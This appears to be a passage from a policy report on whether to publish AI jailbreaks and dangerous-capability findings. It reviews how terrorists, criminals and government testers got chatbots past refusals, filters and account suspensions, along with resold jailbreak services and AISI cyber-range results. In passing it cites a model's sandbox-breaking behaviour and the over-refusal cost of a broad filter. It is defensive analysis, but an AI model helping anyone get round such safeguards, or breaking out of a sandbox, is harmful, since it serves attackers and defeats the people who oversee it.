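Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two examples of real misuse of jailbreaks, one involving the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and the other involving Russian cybercriminals. These examples give only limited support to the objection to publication.

The Boko Haram example comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both major factions had used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to troubleshoot weapons, design explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

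The factions learned to get past safeguards mainly from visiting foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, who taught selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. If a model still refused, trained users could ask these contacts for help. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access to the tools and passed questions up to specialist teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts these teams at five to 20 people.

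Press accounts of the study mention no published jailbreak. The trainers may have learned some of their methods online, so publication could still have contributed indirectly. But the few dozen people they taught in person didn't each need to find a method online, and a rule against publishing jailbreaks would not have applied to the trainers.

The study provides more evidence on uplift. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that chatbots gave the group step-by-step instructions and answers to specific questions, which she considered new compared with the internet and the advice of experienced commanders. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but these are their own impressions. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and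 according to HSToday, she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

The evidence is also a few years old. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, but the former members mostly described what they had seen in 2023 and 2024. AI companies told *The New York Times* that their safeguards had improved significantly since then.

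### Criminals with jailbroken models

One of the Russian-speaking cases comes much closer to the chain of events that the objection requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes how someone called Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026, with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. Another member confirmed them in a detailed reply. On June 21, Trim returned with a product that scans websites for weaknesses using Claude Opus 4.8 and a second model. He said he built it around a Claude access key bought from a reseller for $4.

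*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), from the security company Cato Networks, traces how Trim went from sharing knowledge on the forum to marketing a commercial tool. He clearly published jailbreaks that other criminals read. But he was a criminal himself and wrote for them, so a rule for good-faith testers would not have bound him, and he didn't need a safe harbor. His advertisement also doesn't prove that the tool worked as promised or that anyone used it to break into a website.

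In another case, the security company Trend Micro found that a Russian speaker working alone had used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to speed up a fraud campaign. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) reports that he had run the campaign mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025, stealing passwords and cryptocurrency from supporters of Donald Trump and believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. His Telegram channel had more than 17,000 followers. Because he was already a criminal, the case is evidence that a jailbroken model can make an existing attacker more productive, but weaker evidence that it can create a new one. It also doesn't establish that his jailbreak came from a researcher's publication.

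Other attackers use services that do the jailbreaking for them. Google describes underground services such as Xanthorox, which is advertised as running on its own model but actually relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such a service don't have to read or understand a jailbreak. This weakens the idea that each attacker has to see the publication, since one operator who sees it can pass the benefit on to every customer.

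According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's Talos group, which tracks attackers, studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Talos found similar behavior among hackers of all skill levels. The hackers easily got past safeguards and mostly used closed models, which their developers can monitor and fix.

Much of this evidence comes from attackers who were careless or boastful. The Talos logs were exposed by mistake, Trim was advertising, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked malware developers to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the developers had posted about their activities on Telegram. An attacker who quietly copied a researcher's published jailbreak would probably not appear in these sources, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that attackers don't do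 this.

### Whether attackers need the publication

Tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, are relevant to the second condition. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how its staff tried to get help with terrorist attacks from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots produced information for a car bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards were triggered every time, such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got past all of them with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The investigators then checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the information was good enough to use.

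These tests are a better guide to recent models than the Boko Haram interviews, and they suggest that a determined person often doesn't need a new jailbreak. GAO's investigators did not intend to carry out an attack, so the tests don't measure how many people would. The tests are also an example of publishing a flaw without the technique for exploiting it. GAO named the four chatbots but identified them in the individual results only as Platforms A to D, and in its summary it warned the public that the safeguards failed without explaining how to defeat them.

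Getting some models to fail may take little effort. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that public techniques are still enough to jailbreak some frontier models. This implies that one more publication may add little to what attackers can do, but also that a published technique can stay useful long after developers have had a chance to respond.

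The second implication is that somebody had to publish the techniques that are now public, which people who favor publication may overlook when they say the information is already available. If developers had reliably fixed each technique after it became public, few would still work. Many still do, which suggests that publicity alone has not been enough to get jailbreaks fixed for good, even if it has helped get software patched.

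Reports of jailbreak sales on criminal markets are another clue. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a short June 2026 report by the security company ZeroFox, quotes a member of the forum Exploit who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. Another seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models. ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify such claims. If people do pay for jailbreaks, finding a good one takes some effort, and free publication would save attackers that effort. The low prices suggest the savings would be small, though they could also mean that many of the prompts don't work.

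This evidence suggests that the risk of misuse depends on the kind of jailbreak published. Publishing one more single-prompt jailbreak, like those McGregor and colleagues saw mass-produced at DEF CON, would give an attacker almost nothing. A universal jailbreak that defeats a developer's strongest filters is much harder to find, so publishing one may give an attacker something they could not have found in months of trying.

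### How long a secret holds

An embargo relies on other people not finding the same flaw before it ends. Suppose outsiders rediscover the flaw at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that at least one outsider has found it after T days is then 1 − exp(−rT). Both rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| Length of embargo | r = 0.01 per day | r = 0.001 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 1% |
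| 45 days | 36% | 4% |
| 60 days | 45% | 6% |
| 90 days | 59% | 9% |
| 365 days | 97% | 31% |

A 60-day embargo has about an even chance of holding at the higher rate and almost always holds at the lower one. At either rate, a developer that repairs the flaw in two weeks greatly reduces the risk, so the speed of the repair matters at least as much as how long the tester waits to publish.

The same arithmetic applies to a tester deciding whether to publish a flaw that the developer still hasn't fixed. After a year at the higher rate, someone else almost certainly has the flaw, and the public will probably be the last to learn of it. At the lower rate, there is a 69% chance that nobody else has it, in which case publishing would give it to attackers who would not otherwise have had it.

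Software flaws give a rough idea of how low r can be. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that vendors mostly didn't know about. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year, which corresponds to r = 0.00016, or a 1% chance of discovery over 60 days. These flaws were probably harder to find than most, because somebody had chosen to keep the exploits for their value.

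Simple jailbreaks must have a far higher rate, given how quickly the DEF CON participants produced them. The rate for universal jailbreaks of well-defended models is unknown, and it probably also changes over time. Many people attack a new model in its first days, often starting from the same public techniques, so two of them may well find the same weakness in the same week, and then nobody else may find it for months.

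Publication can do harm even when the rediscovery rate is high. The outsider who rediscovers a flaw may be another honest tester. If it is an attacker, one attacker has the technique, whereas publication makes it available to everyone who wants it. The formula gives the chance that at least one outsider knows about the flaw, not the number who do.

### Pliny's two decisions

Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous tester known for jailbreaking new models and announcing it on X, made opposite choices about publication in June and July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed shortly afterwards to have bypassed the model's restrictions on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny published screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape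 how the model behaves.

Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Its strongest protections are separate filters, and it said that persuading the model to continue after a refusal does not remove them. It also said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If Anthropic was right, the publication did not meet the fourth condition, because the answers would not have given an attacker any real help. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it addressed specific examples, which it could do only because Pliny had published them.

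Criminals were interested in the same model at the same time. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking user of the ReHub forum claimed on June 10 to have extracted Fable 5's system prompt and used weaknesses in it to get past restrictions on security topics. The user shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. ZeroFox found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram. The ReHub user may have copied from Pliny or worked independently. If they worked independently, outsiders rediscovered the prompt within about a day, and Pliny not publishing it would have protected very little.

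Eleven days later, Trim's product also used material from Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trim adapted one of its prompts from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt for use with the older Claude Opus 4.8. It is not clear who leaked it. If Pliny did, this would be the closest publicly known example of a tester's publication ending up in a criminal tool. The part useful to Trim would then have been the background material that Pliny posted with the screenshots, and Anthropic's rebuttal of the jailbreak claim would not have addressed that risk.

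There is no sign that attackers went on to misuse Fable 5. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving other Claude models, and says the company found no malicious activity on Fable or the related Mythos models. This is mildly reassuring about the June publication. But Anthropic can report only what it detects, and the US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended in mid-June, which left attackers less time to try.

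In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided not to release it. If the claim was true, withholding it was probably the right decision, because universal jailbreaks are the kind attackers are least likely to find themselves. Withholding the method kept readers from copying it, though someone else could still find it.

Withholding a jailbreak has drawbacks too. Anthropic could examine the June screenshots and dispute them within days, but outsiders who have never seen a jailbreak can't tell whether it worked or recognize the method if attackers later use it. Withholding it also doesn't help get it fixed unless the tester gives the details to the developer or to someone who can pass them on.

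## Findings about dangerous biological and cyber capabilities

A tester who keeps a jailbreak secret can still help an attacker, because knowing that a model can do something may be useful by itself. Suppose a biologist announces that a certain chatbot gives expert advice on working with a dangerous virus, but withholds the questions and answers. Someone hoping to start an outbreak now knows which chatbot to try and that it is probably worth the effort.

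A jailbreak is a fault in a model's safeguards, which the developer can address with a better filter, but a dangerous capability is in the model itself and remains after that fix. An embargo usually lasts until the developer has repaired the flaw, so it has no obvious end for a capability finding.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risks of spreading true information, and classified the main types in *Information Hazards* (2011). Three of these types are relevant here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known.

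Drawing attention to a threat can help attackers choose a method. Most conceivable ways to do harm would fail, so an attacker who learns what worries experts can skip much of the search. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote that his side had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Qaeda started a weapons program but never carried out a biological attack, so attention alone was not enough.

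Whether an announcement does more harm than good depends partly on how many attackers already know what it reveals. Suppose the number of attackers already attempting an attack is *a*, an announcement brings in *d* more, and defenders who hear it cut every attacker's chance of success by a fraction *f*. The expected number of successful attacks falls if (*a* + *d*)(1 − *f*) < *a*, or equivalently if *f* > *d*/(*a* + *d*).

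If, hypothetically, 1,000 criminals already use AI for hacking and an announcement attracts 50 more, defenders need to cut the attackers' success rate by only about 5% to offset the increase. If two groups are pursuing a biological weapon and an announcement attracts one more, defenders need to cut the success rate by a third. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the comparison explains why people who favor openness about cyberattacks may reasonably hesitate about biology.

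Evidence suggests that many cyberattackers already use AI without needing an announcement that it is worth trying. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought their tools gave them no new capability.

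### Four levels of disclosure

A tester who finds a dangerous capability can publish some of what they know and keep the rest. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What the tester publishes | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can help with a certain dangerous task | A reason to try that model |
| Measurement | How the test worked, how often the model succeeded, and whether its safeguards were on | A better idea of how reliable the help is and what it costs |
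| Prompts | The exact questions or instructions | A way to get similar answers, and possibly an expert's view of which problems matter |
| Outputs | The model's answers | The help itself, with no need to use the model |

The first level is mostly an attention hazard, the last is a data hazard, and prompts can be either. An expert who writes twenty questions about a weapon has to decide which steps are difficult, and a reader could learn from that choice without seeing an answer. The companies' biological bounties therefore have a good reason to keep their test questions confidential.

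A description of how the capability was measured helps readers most in judging the finding. "The model can help build a weapon" could mean that it repeated information from an encyclopedia or that it corrected a specialist's mistake. Readers need to know who scored the answers and what people could achieve without the model. Researchers can publish most of this in general terms, though a very detailed description of the scoring would reveal the answers.

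Testers also share the last level with people they trust. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a *New York Times* story reprinted by The Star, describes transcripts scientists had shared in which chatbots explained how to make and use such weapons. One scientist quoted in the story, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested a chatbot for its maker before its release. Showing a journalist the transcript lets someone outside the company check that the answer exists, but each person who receives a copy might leak it.

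### The H5N1 papers

Biologists argued about these levels long before chatbots could discuss biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, separately produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the results suggested that H5N1 might be able to start a human pandemic. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

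In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, so nobody could keep its existence secret, and the dispute was over the other levels.

The plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognize a dangerous strain in the wild. But no organization had a working system for deciding who qualified. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of work and later extended it to about a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favored eventually publishing the research in full.

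At the end of March, the board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The members had heard new information, including that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports implied, and they gave weight to the work's value for pandemic surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had designed the meeting to reach that result. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

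The board's reversal shows that a plan to publish part of a finding can fail if nobody has arranged beforehand who may see the rest. It isn't evidence that full publication was safe, although it is sometimes taken as a victory for openness.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report on experiments that modify viruses and other pathogens with pandemic potential, called on the US Department of Health and Human Services to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks. A government can explain this without publishing experimental details.

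### Gaps in DNA screening

By 2025 biologists had a way to restrict access to part of a paper. Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot customers who ask for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could help someone get past that software. They used openly available AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, then ran them through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the variants.

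The researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft, handled this much as a security team would handle a software bug. They told the makers of the screening software, worked with them to improve it, and tested it again. On average, the improved programs caught about 97% of the variants that the researchers thought most likely to still work. The team never made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

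*Science* published the overall approach, the main results and the warning that screening had a weakness. The paper's sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, which sorted them into tiers by hazard. People must apply for access. IBBIS checks who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they may use the material. IBBIS can release material later if the danger passes.

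Neither the developer of the flawed product nor the researchers who found the flaw decide who sees the evidence, which is an advantage over an NDA with an AI company. But a scientist without a recognized employer may struggle to show a legitimate purpose for seeing it, as independent testers do when they apply for vetted access to a model.

This arrangement works well partly because few people needed the restricted material. A few software makers could improve screening for many DNA companies before the public knew about the problem. By contrast, most of the people who had to act on the cyber findings of December 2026 could not be reached privately.

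### The Zero Energy results

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The institute published a great deal about how it measured this. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The medians for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours and $168.

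AISI also gave reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was disabled. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organizations. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

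These caveats are a strong argument for publishing measurements along with the headline result. A company that read only that AI had beaten a hardened network might conclude that its own defenses were useless. The details would let it see that the test is weak evidence about networks where people respond to alarms. An attacker learns from the same details that an attempt might be cheap, but not how to get the model version without safeguards that AISI used.

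Withholding the prompt would have provided very little protection in this case. The models were given the goal of taking control of the research part of the network and worked out the rest themselves. Autonomous models weaken the distinction between the first and third levels, because someone who knows that a model can do a task may only need to ask for it. In that situation, the main barriers are the developer's filters and account checks.

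The news also gave attackers limited new information, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier and had itself put the model in its "Critical" category for cyber capability. AISI mostly confirmed this and described the evidence. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) then told organizations that the risks they faced had changed, a warning NCSC could hardly have given every British organization in confidence.

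### Weaknesses in encryption

The public learned far less about a second finding that week. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses did not pose an immediate threat to the public or affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

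The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when." They did not name the affected algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they had restricted access to the research. They recommended switching to post-quantum encryption, and both planned to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

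Naming the safe option without naming the broken one is a clever compromise because users can act on it, while attackers may be encouraged but gain little else. But it left room for rumor. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that the statement leaves unclear whether the weaknesses affect the kind of mathematics that protects Bitcoin transactions. It also describes two US notices from December 2 that were hard to reconcile. One reported no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, which it issued alone, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

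The dispute was also about whether the research should continue. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work. On December 8, the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked companies to pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

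Pausing research is different from withholding its results. If a lab never finds a weakness, nobody can steal it from that lab, but the lab also can't warn anyone, and someone else may find it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

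The joint statement supports her. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, and VandeHei reports that Google was making similar progress, to a lesser extent. If three American companies got this far at about the same time, others probably could too. The fear of theft is also reasonable, but it mainly justifies better security at the labs. A pause also wouldn't protect messages that spies have already recorded in the hope of decrypting them later.

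AISI is a government institute that had access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the two companies were testing their own models. None of them risked a ban or a lawsuit, and none is the kind of independent tester that a safe harbor would protect. Still, they had to make the same decision about publication as an unaffiliated researcher with the same finding, because an attacker can do the same things with a published result regardless of who employed its author.

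An unaffiliated researcher would have found it harder to make that decision well. Anthropic and OpenAI could consult the government for months about timing, while David Kuszmar, who found that ChatGPT would help with malicious software, could not get the FBI interested.

### GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four chatbots covertly, which put it closer to an ordinary tester's position, and all four eventually helped with attack plans. Someone without GAO's official standing who ran the same tests would have good reason to worry about losing their accounts.

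According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. It used usage statistics from April 2026 to pick the four most popular chatbots, then randomly assigned each a scenario and a letter from A to D.

GAO said that the information in the plans wasn't new but that the chatbots had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. It warned that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience. This claim of uplift is plausible, but GAO ran only four covert tests and didn't compare people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. It also didn't test biological weapons or hacking, so its results are at best indirect evidence about those.

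GAO finished the report on October 16 and published it on November 18. Of the four levels, its public summary covers the existence of the capability and much of the measurement, but omits the prompts, the outputs and the names behind the individual results.

Readers lost little from not knowing the chatbots' names because all four failed. If one had resisted, a school or hospital choosing between them would have wanted to know which, and the companies whose chatbots failed would have avoided embarrassment that might make them improve. Each scenario was also randomly assigned to only two chatbots, so readers can't tell whether one that helped with the bombing would also have helped in the grid scenario.

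### What secrecy costs

People who object to hiding capability findings point out that the findings inform others as well as attackers. Hospitals have to decide how much to spend on security, companies which models to let their staff use, and legislators whether to change the law. If only developers and intelligence agencies know what models can do, everyone else has to make these decisions without that information.

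Lawmakers can get confidential briefings, but they can't easily use them to persuade voters or answer a lobbyist in public. The sources they can cite are often vague. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short background paper for Congress, notes that "some researchers argue" AI could be misused to produce dangerous biological and chemical compounds. A public measurement of how much current models help people produce them would give Congress firmer evidence to debate.

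Secrecy also makes governments harder to hold accountable. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He approves of the government's approach to the encryption findings, but compares the wider system to "a secret regulatory regime." If officials hold back a model because of its capabilities, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was right or whether a competitor's model was treated the same way.

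This is a convincing case for publishing that a capability exists and how someone measured it, but a weak one for publishing prompts or outputs. A hospital can decide to install updates faster, and a senator can write a law, without instructions for an attack.

Even the case for announcing that a capability exists depends on whether the people who hear about it can act on it. Millions of organizations have to change their encryption, so someone had to tell the public. If a model could help with a particular biological weapon, and the only useful response were for a few DNA companies to screen for one more sequence, it would make sense to tell those companies privately and announce the capability after they had acted.

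### Open-weight models

Deciding whether to publish is hardest when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and the release can't be undone. Attackers who learn of a capability in a hosted model like GPT-6.2 Astra have to go through a service where the developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and ban people. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer faces none of these controls, and can often remove the refusals the model learned in training. A tester who announces that an open-weight model has a dangerous capability may therefore point attackers to a tool that will stay available permanently.

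The developer can't fix the copies people already have, so protection depends entirely on others. This makes secrecy more harmful, even though it also makes it tempting. DNA companies can screen orders better, network owners can strengthen their defenses, and websites can stop offering the download. They will act sooner if they know about the problem. In a similar case, Wittmann and colleagues could not recall the openly available design tools they had used, so they got the screening software improved instead.

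An embargo on findings about an open-weight model also can't end when the flaw is fixed, because no fix will come. Either it lasts forever or somebody has to choose an end date for another reason, such as DNA companies having updated their software.

Findings about hosted models can give early warning of dangerous capabilities, because open-weight models tend to catch up. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. It cautioned that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability. But open-weight models can be useful to criminals without being the best. The NCSC partly blamed the rise in AI-assisted attacks on "cheap, capable open models."

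The gap between hosted and open-weight models limits how long a tester can wait before warning defenders. If open-weight models will gain a capability L months after hosted ones, and defenders need D months to prepare, the tester should warn them within L − D months of hosted models gaining it. For instance, if the gap is six months and defenders need four, a warning that comes more than two months in is late. If defenders need eight, even an immediate warning leaves them exposed for two months.

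The calculation leaves out the possibility that a warning shortens the gap, since developers of open-weight models may aim for a capability once they learn it is possible. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. It is a reason to say as little as possible about how the hosted model acquired the capability, but a poor reason to withhold the warning, because developers already compete to improve their models at coding and science and would probably reach the same capability anyway.

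## The Fable 5 dispute and who judges how serious a finding is

If a rule treats dangerous findings differently from minor ones, someone has to decide which findings are dangerous. In June 2026, a sharp disagreement between the US government and Anthropic about one reported jailbreak led to an AI model going offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied.

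Researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the US government. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Amazon told Anthropic first. The two companies had close ties, since Amazon is a Glasswing partner and offers Claude through its cloud service.

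On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), written by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented." On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

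### The two accounts

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the affair as a misunderstanding. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

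Administration officials called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner," according to CNAS. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official thought the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. CNAS says the order came after Anthropic failed to patch the flaw and take Fable 5 offline right away.

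The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. The flaw could have been minor and officials could have overreacted, even if they had a fair complaint about Anthropic's response. Anthropic can't have had long to respond, because the order came only three days after the release. The charge of recklessness can't be checked, because little is public about what the two sides told each other in those days.

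Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities in its June 12 statement, but acknowledged the exploit demonstration as well in its June 30 post. It still called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Yet in its published list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, Anthropic put exploit development under "high-risk dual use," which it expected to block. A demonstration can fall well short of a usable attack, so Anthropic may have been right. But an official who saw exploit code from a model that was supposed to refuse such requests had some reason to worry.

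### The retest

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report and evidence with the government and Amazon, and checked whether less capable models could do the same things. Many of these models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested could produce the same result as the exploit demonstration, and lists eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

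This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so the serious worry was what the technique might extract when aimed at harder targets. We can't judge that from weaker models matching Fable 5 on easy vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any capabilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe how hard it had looked for them.

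### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic responded by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one specific technique, and it could sound stronger than it is. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63). Real attempts probably aren't independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might catch the person long before the hundredth, so the true risk could be much lower. A success rate over repeated attempts would be more useful than the figure Anthropic gave.

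The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5's filters already refused an unusually wide "safety margin" of probably innocent requests, so that a minor jailbreak would reach only harmless material. When the filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms the change caused. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article on the episode, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, gives one example. Its author was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the filter switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

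The successor model suggests that some of this harm was avoidable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added no safety, though Anthropic may not have known in June how to remove them. Treating a finding as more serious than it is causes harm, in this case partly to honest programmers.

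### What outsiders confirmed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it concerns the safeguards in general. Resilient Cyber says CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had done so.

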